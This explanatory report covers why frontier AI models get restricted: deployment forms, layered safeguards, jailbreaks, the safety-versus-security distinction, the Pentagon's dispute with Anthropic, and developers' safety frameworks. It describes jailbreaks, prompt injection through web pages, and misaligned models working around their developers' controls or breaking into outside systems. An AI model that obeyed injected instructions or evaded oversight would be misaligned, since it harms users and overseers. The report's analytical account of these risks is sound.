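# Security and Safety Reasons for Restricting AI Models: What Counts as an Unsafe Deployment

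## What it means to deploy a model and to restrict it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, mostly to sell access to them. Sometimes a company withholds a model or sells access to only some of its capabilities, and sometimes a government intervenes. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software. In June it released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but soon suspended access to both after an order from the US Commerce Department. The usual reason for such restrictions is that releasing the model, or releasing it more widely, would be unsafe. People mean different things by "unsafe", and telling those meanings apart requires knowing what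 these models are, how they reach users, and who can restrict them.

### Why one model can do so many things

Engineers build a frontier model by training a neural network on examples rather than programming it task by task. The network is a very large web of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm corrects the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower examples and with rewards for good answers.

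The model's breadth comes mostly from the first stage of training. The data includes computer programs, medical texts and discussions of old security flaws, and a single set of weights is trained on all of it, with no separate module for medicine or hacking. Finding a flaw in software also takes much the same skill as writing software, since both depend on working out what code will do when it runs. Training a model to program better therefore also makes it better at finding flaws, whether or not the developer wants that.

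Models can develop abilities that their developers did not aim for. Anthropic tested what it calls Mythos-class models (Mythos Preview and later models of that level) on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. It had not explicitly trained them for this task, but they did better than sophisticated models dedicated to proteins. So a company cannot reliably tell what a model can do from its intended purpose, and has to test the model to find out.

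Customers rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines one or more models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters, web access and other software. A system becomes an agent when it has tools and code that lets it plan over many steps, so that it can run programs or browse the web with little supervision. Many restrictions leave the model's weights unchanged and alter only the surrounding software or who may use the system.

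### Forms of deployment, and what the developer can take back

Deploying a model means making it available for use. The narrowest form is internal deployment, in which a company's staff use the model for the company's own code and research. Some models are never released more widely. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an unreleased "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) suggested several good reasons for keeping it internal: it might be highly specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous for release, or likely to speed up competitors. A company can switch off an internal model at any time, but it cannot so easily undo what the model has already done, such as writing code that is now in the company's products. Outsiders also know least about this form of deployment, though California's SB 53 makes developers explain how they manage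 catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

The next stage is deployment to a few vetted customers. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview this way, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The developer knows who each customer is and can cut one off without disturbing the others. However, cutting off a customer does not erase what it has already learned from the model, such as a flaw in a widely used program.

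A public service reaches far more people, through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can change the safeguards for everybody at once, ban an account, or withdraw the model altogether. It cannot recall answers the model has already given, and someone can use those answers to train a second, weaker model, a practice called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, and Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distil Claude. Distillation can therefore copy some of a model's abilities even if the weights never leave the server, and withdrawing the model later does not undo that.

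The widest form of deployment is publishing the weights for download. This lets people who could never afford to train a frontier model study one, adapt it to a minority language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. But publication is irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it. Users can also train the safeguards away, and the developer can't see them do it or make them install a fix. Theft of the weights would have the same effect without the developer choosing to publish, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

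Some developers move through these forms of deployment in stages, giving a model to progressively larger groups, so that they can find problems while they can still reverse the release.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a deployed model. Developers layer several of them so that if a harmful request gets past one, the next may still stop it. This is called defence in depth.

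The innermost layer of restriction is in the model's weights. During post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and it learns to refuse them. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less to refuse. Outside the model, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests or outputs and block those they flag as harmful. Fable 5's classifiers redirect requests instead of blocking them. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or one that looks like distillation, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

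Monitoring is slower but covers more activity. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks that run across many requests and that a check of any single request would miss. In the last layer, the developer checks who the customer is and what they intend to do before granting access to the riskier abilities.

The trained refusals and any gaps left by filtered data are the only layers that come with the weights. Classifiers, monitoring and account checks all run on the developer's side, so someone who downloads the model doesn't get them. This is a large part of why some people worry about open weights but not about the same model offered as a service.

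A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different forbidden requests, and narrow if it works for only one or a few. The paper also explains why jailbreaks persist. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. No set of examples covers everything a person might type, so the line the model learns is always somewhat off, and a patient attacker can keep looking for the places where it is wrong as the developer patches the ones already found.

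Anthropic conceded at Fable 5's launch that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. Its stated aim was to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. If that is the right aim, a report that someone has jailbroken a model is, by itself, little evidence that the deployment is unsafe. It also matters how many requests the jailbreak works on, what it unlocks, and whether the other layers of defense would have caught it. Stricter classifiers also block more innocent requests, and Anthropic admitted that it had set Fable 5's stricter than would be ideal.

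### The companies and agencies involved

The three developers that matter most are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each has published a policy that names the levels of model ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the models. Both exist to measure and improve the security of AI systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving them early versions of its classifiers, along with models at every level of protection from none to full, so that their staff could look for ways around the safeguards before and after release. The work is voluntary, and the company decides what to do about any weaknesses the testers report.

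CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026, the five major American developers had all agreed to let it test models before release, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations. Developers frequently provide these models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes sense because testers learn little about what a model can do when it keeps refusing their requests.

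The center's position in government is less settled than its testing. As of May, it had no permanent legal standing. In September President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains. By October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story about a request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about their independence.

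The Commerce Department can also restrict exports, which is the power it used in June 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, has a different role under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. The public cannot catch them either, because the White House disclosed neither the testing framework nor its metrics when it announced in August that the framework was final (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes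 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

### Restrictions, from mild to severe

A restriction is any measure by a developer or a government that delays, limits, conditions or withdraws access to a model. The mildest is more testing before release, which a developer can require of itself or invite outsiders to do. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary commitment with President Trump that includes checks by an independent outside auditor. Laws can also add conditions, as SB 53 does by requiring developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it.

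Blocking topics is a stricter measure. In practice the developer does this, because it runs the classifiers, although a government can press for it. The blocks can be broad. For example, Anthropic temporarily redirected most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to the older model, including harmless ones.

Trusted access means giving a model's riskier abilities only to users whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. One example is Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. The developer and the government can choose the users together. Anthropic said it would expand access in consultation with the US government, and Executive Order 14409 offers developers a way to select "trusted partners" with federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no public criteria for who qualifies.

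Delaying release is another way to restrict a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recalls that in April Anthropic made broader access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, which took about two months. The executive order allows for a shorter delay, in which a developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. This delay is also voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The weakness, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, is that a major developer could decline to take part.

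The developer of any hosted model can recall it, which means withdrawing it after it is already in use. The US government also caused a recall in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Anthropic cut off all public access. An order from the same month disclaimed any licensing power, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to compare the two approaches. Neither a company nor a government can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

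The most severe measure is to stop training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by a group that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. These are companies' promises about their own conduct. A legislature could presumably turn them into law, but Executive Order 14409 does not, since its disclaimer covers developing models as well as releasing them.

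Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but their releases make it hard to treat "unsafe" as a simple property of a model. In June 2026 Anthropic considered the model fit for the general public with a set of classifiers on. With some of those classifiers off, it considered the model fit for selected defenders but not for the general public. The Commerce Department then acted against the version with the classifiers on. Someone who calls either release unsafe might be objecting to what the model can do, who would get access to it, how well the safeguards work, or what the model might do without being asked.

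## How safety reasons differ from security reasons

A safety reason for restricting a model is that it may cause harm nobody intended, including through misalignment, where the model pursues goals or takes actions that its developer and user did not authorise. A security reason is that an adversary may use, steal or manipulate the model to cause harm. The difference affects which evidence is relevant and which officials decide.

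### Accident and attack

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. They consider an AI system safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and secure if it is resilient to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line that may garble it. So she also sends a checksum, a short number S = CRC(m) that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob receives some message m′, calculates CRC(m′) and compares it with S. If the two differ, he knows that something went wrong on the way. Suppose instead that Eve controls the line and wants to deceive Bob. She replaces the message with her own and sends a matching checksum, so Bob's check passes. To prevent this, Alice shares a secret key k only with Bob and sends a message authentication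 code, S = MAC(m, k), which Eve cannot calculate without the key.

A checksum is very good at catching random noise but useless against an attacker who deliberately alters the message. Evidence that an AI model rarely fails in ordinary use has the same limitation, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Someone worried about accidents can ask how often a failure happens, but someone worried about attackers has to ask whether an attacker could cause it at all. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times might happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. If L(x) is the harm that results from an input x, safety engineers want a low average of L(x) over the inputs that people usually send, while security engineers want a low maximum over every input that an adversary could choose.

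A developer whose model gave no dangerous answers in a million ordinary conversations has good evidence about its safety but little about its security. Conversely, a jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail against an attacker, but as Qi and colleagues point out, the same safeguards may still prevent plenty of accidental harm.

### Where the line leaves gaps

Intent is hard to use as a dividing line when several people are involved. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank, and the chatbot writes one. The fraudster means harm, so this is hardly an accident, but he used the model in the ordinary way and didn't attack it. Lin and colleagues define security as covering attacks on the system, so strictly this case falls outside it. Whether it fits their definition of safety depends on whose intentions count. They list deliberate misuse under security in their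 examples, but they also note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* puts malicious use under safety and keeps "security" for technical interference such as hacking and leaks.

Qi and colleagues instead typically use "safety" to mean preventing harm that a system does to the world, and "security" to mean protecting the system from malicious outsiders. By these definitions, the fraudster's letter is a safety problem. Under both approaches, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety problem, and a thief copying a model's weights is a security problem. The approaches differ on how to classify misuse, which many restrictions on frontier models are meant to prevent.

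For decisions about restricting a model, misuse fits better under security, because a determined fraudster, like Eve, keeps trying and adapts to whatever the developer does. Some cases fall in between. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of the result. A misaligned model is also hard to classify. It belongs under safety because nobody intended what it does. But if it is working around its developer's controls, its average behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do, and the developer has to plan for the worst case, as Alice does with Eve.

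### Three meanings of "security"

Computer-security specialists mostly use "security" to mean protecting the model itself. Lin and colleagues describe this in terms of an asset (such as the weights or the training data), an adversary who targets it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. Examples include theft of the weights and data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in the training data so that the model later misbehaves. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, specialists agree that AI security covers this kind of protection but define safety much more loosely.

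Politicians more often use "security" to mean protecting people from criminals and hostile states that might use a model. These groups can misuse a model without stealing it. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that helps a hacker, or a developer can publish its weights for anyone to use.

"National security" is also a legal ground on which a state may act, and in this sense "security" is much less closely tied to what the model does. Governments invoke it to control exports, exclude suppliers and keep evidence secret. They may be worried that a model will be stolen or misused, that their army cannot get a tool it wants, or that a rival country can. When an official says that a model raises security concerns, it helps to know which of these the official means, because evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

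### The institutes change their names

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the institute would concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

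Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the original remit. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister when the institute began in 2023, had said that it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the paper that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with the harms the government institute was dropping. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) partly addressed this in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that other programmes in the department would handle bias, such as a challenge that supports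 new ways of reducing it. This is less than having an institute test frontier models for bias, but it means the government had not abandoned the subject.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made a different complaint, that the new remit seemed to cover only harms with a clear perpetrator, which was like worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring whether the plane is safe. This was a fair objection to the press release, which does not mention models acting on their own, but less fair to the institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. The institute therefore kept the most extreme safety risk in its remit and gave up some of the everyday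 ones.

Other critics disliked the change for nearly opposite reasons. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) argued that the institute's focus on risk was already too narrow, and that the government should have turned it into a hub for good practice in using AI. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf worried about the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, warning that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready.

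The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would also look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Its listed duties do not specifically cover American models that pursue the wrong goals, and they do not mention bias. They do include a duty unrelated to testing, which is to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick complained that people had long used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. A year later, he invoked national security to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

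MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defending the change as a new name for the same core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Carson was right about testing for dangerous capabilities, which the centre has continued. But someone who cared about misalignment or bias had more reason to agree with Carvao.

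### What the label changes in practice

Calling an issue a security matter tends to reduce the number of people who decide it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. Its main example is early government access to models under Executive Order 14409, which uses a classified threshold. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law. RUSI accepts that governments may need such access but objects to hidden criteria.

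The "security" label often brings secrecy too. Kyle said that Britain would share the results of some of the institute's model tests with allies but not discuss them publicly. There is a decent argument for this. Qi and colleagues recall that when the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries, it often found safety techniques easier to share, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. A detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards has the same drawback. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in the tests, and security work doesn't have to be secret. The U.S. Department of Commerce, for example, told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations.

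Nationality matters for security but rarely for safety. A model that malfunctions is no more dangerous for a Canadian user than for an American one. The June 2026 order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, which makes sense only if the concern was that some of them might be adversaries. In September 2026 the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from testers in Britain, an ally, until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners saw them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior official who gave a blunter reason, "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. That sounds more like wanting American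 officials to go first than a description of a risk. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that by mid-October, after work with the developers and the US government, the British institute was evaluating the latest models.

A difference in name can also matter little in practice. Canada still has an AI *Safety* Institute, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* commits that institute and the British *Security* Institute to sharing methods for testing models. But Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security, so the signatories of a treaty on "AI safety" could understand the term differently.

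Harms that involve no attacker are the easiest to overlook when AI risks are treated as security problems. Lin and colleagues count bias as a safety problem because flaws in the system can cause it without an attacker. An agency that looks for attackers will therefore tend to miss it. A focus on safety can also leave security risks unaddressed. Qi and colleagues give the example of American medical devices, whose makers already had to follow rules for managing safety risks. Regulators still had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to consider hackers, and Congress had to pass a law in 2022.

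Whether a failure is labeled a safety or a security problem may also affect who is liable for it. Qi and colleagues call American law murky on this point, but on their reading, a company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user still got past its safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer describing a failure as an attack.

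### Three hard cases

As a rough test, there is a safety reason to restrict a model if the harm could happen even when everyone who handles the model means well, and a security reason if the harm requires an adversary. Sometimes both kinds of reason apply independently. For example, an agent that runs part of a power grid might switch off the wrong substation by mistake, and a hacker might also deliberately make it do so.

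When a user tricks a model into attacking a company's network, perhaps by presenting the job as a training exercise, the user intends harm, so this is misuse and a security matter. Yet developers usually build the safeguard that failed here, the model's trained refusal, with safety methods. As Qi and colleagues describe it, such training makes harmful behavior less frequent on average, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. In a variant called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and an innocent user's agent carries them out. This is also a security matter, because the attacker intends harm even though the user does not.

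A model might also break into an outside system while pursuing a harmless task. If neither the developer nor the user wanted this, the reason to restrict the model is a safety one. For the people who run the outside system, it is also a security breach. After several real incidents of models entering outside systems, CNA reported that the White House was weighing the cybersecurity risks. To fix the safety problem, the developer has to change how the model behaves, but the system's owner still has to fix the vulnerability it used.

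Stolen weights run without safeguards raise security problems in every sense of the word. The developer has failed to protect the model, the thief may use it against people, and if the thief works for a foreign state, governments will treat the theft as a matter of national security. There is also a less obvious safety problem. The thief lacks the developer's classifiers and monitoring, so nobody may notice if the model starts doing something that even the thief did not want. Limiting which customers get a model does little about these problems because a thief can take the weights of an unreleased model, so the developer has to protect the weights before anyone steals them.

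In all these cases, an adversary breaches the system before the system harms somebody, which is why Qi and colleagues say that security is often a precondition of safety. However, the two can conflict. Lin and colleagues note that openness about how a model works helps engineers find its faults but may also reveal weaknesses to attackers.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In the best-known American dispute about AI and national security, the government complained that a model was too restricted. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department under a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for two exceptions. It did not want Claude to run fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable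 and would endanger soldiers and civilians. This is a safety reason in the strict sense. The other exception was mass surveillance of Americans, which Anthropic objected to as a violation of their rights.

The talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with it. The designation rested on two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the second of which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

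None of this implied that Claude was too dangerous to release. The public could still use it, and the next day it became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. The department had wanted to use Claude more widely than Anthropic would allow.

The government's case is about dependence on a supplier. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the evidence that persuaded the D.C. Circuit appeals court. Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. This would be a serious problem for a commander in combat, even if the supplier's motives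 were good. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the Pentagon cannot ignore.

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to target hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries is neither. The government can also simply buy from another company instead of labeling a supplier a security risk. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from eight other companies on its classified systems.

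The courts have split. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the section 3252 designation and permanently blocked the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, and had broken the law on how agencies make decisions. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The court concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic, and described the government's reasoning as an "empty invocation of national security", quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the technology trade association CCIA.

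In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. It rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

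Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the word implies ill intent because it comes at the end of that list. The majority took it to mean only controlling something skilfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was aiming at deliberate, deceptive subversion and that the majority had made a security threat out of any contractor able to enforce limits on its product that the department finds unreasonable.

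Henderson's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of security. The majority's reading doesn't require an adversary, and without one the concern is mostly about reliability. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". Anthropic had raised a similar concern when it refused to let the military use Claude to run autonomous weapons, but the judges concluded that the military could reasonably refuse to use the model at all.

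The facts behind the ruling are also open to dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. Anthropic had also resolved the cases where the model refused tasks. The firm asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk too.

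Both decisions stand because the two courts ruled on different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude off its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it may not forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the request as still open in November. Such requests rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California court give this one a better chance than most.

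## How developers decide that a deployment is unsafe

Most restrictions on frontier models start with the developer, well before a court or ministry gets involved. Each of the three leading companies works from a published document: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The documents use different terms but largely the same reasoning.

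### From a severe harm to a decision

A developer first identifies which harms are serious enough to plan for. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives examples, such as threats to human existence, and Google refers to "severe" harm, but neither gives a figure. OpenAI excludes lesser harms from its framework, so in 2025 it removed persuasion and left that risk to its ordinary usage rules. Google still lists harmful manipulation, so a model that was very good at changing people's beliefs could trigger Google's procedure but not OpenAI's.

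The company then works backwards from the harm to a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm significantly more likely. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. Anthropic's first threshold in this area is based on nearly the same kind of person, someone with an undergraduate science degree.

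OpenAI compares the help a model provides with what the tools available in 2021 could offer, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if several rival models already offer the same help. The company considers those rivals only later, when it judges the remaining risk.

To test what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound. Google sets an alert slightly below each of its main thresholds because a model may improve before the next full assessment. Anthropic has largely stopped naming tests in advance, arguing that AI is developing too quickly.

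A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. OpenAI's staff have to list the plausible ways the deployment could lead to the harm and show that something blocks each one. If the concern is malicious users, they can argue that nobody can get the model to use the dangerous ability, that monitors will catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that the people with access won't misuse it. They need different arguments for a model that might cause the harm by itself, such as that it has no channel for doing so. At its higher thresholds, Google asks for a "safety case", a written argument that others can assess, showing how the company has reduced the risk.

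Finally, somebody judges the risk that is left and decides whether to go ahead.

Under all three frameworks, releasing a model that could walk a chemistry student through making a nerve agent is unsafe if its safeguards are too weak to keep that help from people who would use it. The capability alone does not make the release unsafe. Anthropic's chief executive likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them (Amodei, 2026).

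At OpenAI's Critical level, the decision also depends on safeguards, but it comes during training instead of at release. The framework tells the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches that level, but only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that are good enough for it.

### How much risk is acceptable

The frameworks are least definite about the final judgement.

| Company | Acceptable risk | Who decides | Can rivals' conduct relax the standard? |
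|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | Yes, on three conditions |
| Google | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level" | The "appropriate governance function" | Yes, as one factor in judging misuse |

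None of these phrases specifies a number, so outsiders can't use them to check a decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism of the wording is fair, although OpenAI's staff do have to record how well each safeguard works and what risk remains.

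Anthropic can approve a deployment that carries a large risk if the benefits are larger, and it has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. OpenAI and Google instead aim to reduce risk to a certain level, though Google adds that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust help choose the company's directors. Google doesn't say who makes up its "governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's current version, calls the new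 section on governance thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

Holding back a model with better safeguards prevents little harm if criminals can already use an equally capable one with few safeguards. Google uses this reasoning directly. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. If Anthropic relies on this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public.

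Measuring risk against competitors lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. OpenAI's conditions slow this decline but may not stop it, because a company can still lower its standards along with its competitors as long as it stays slightly above the worst of them.

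### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was stricter than this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

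The policy justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

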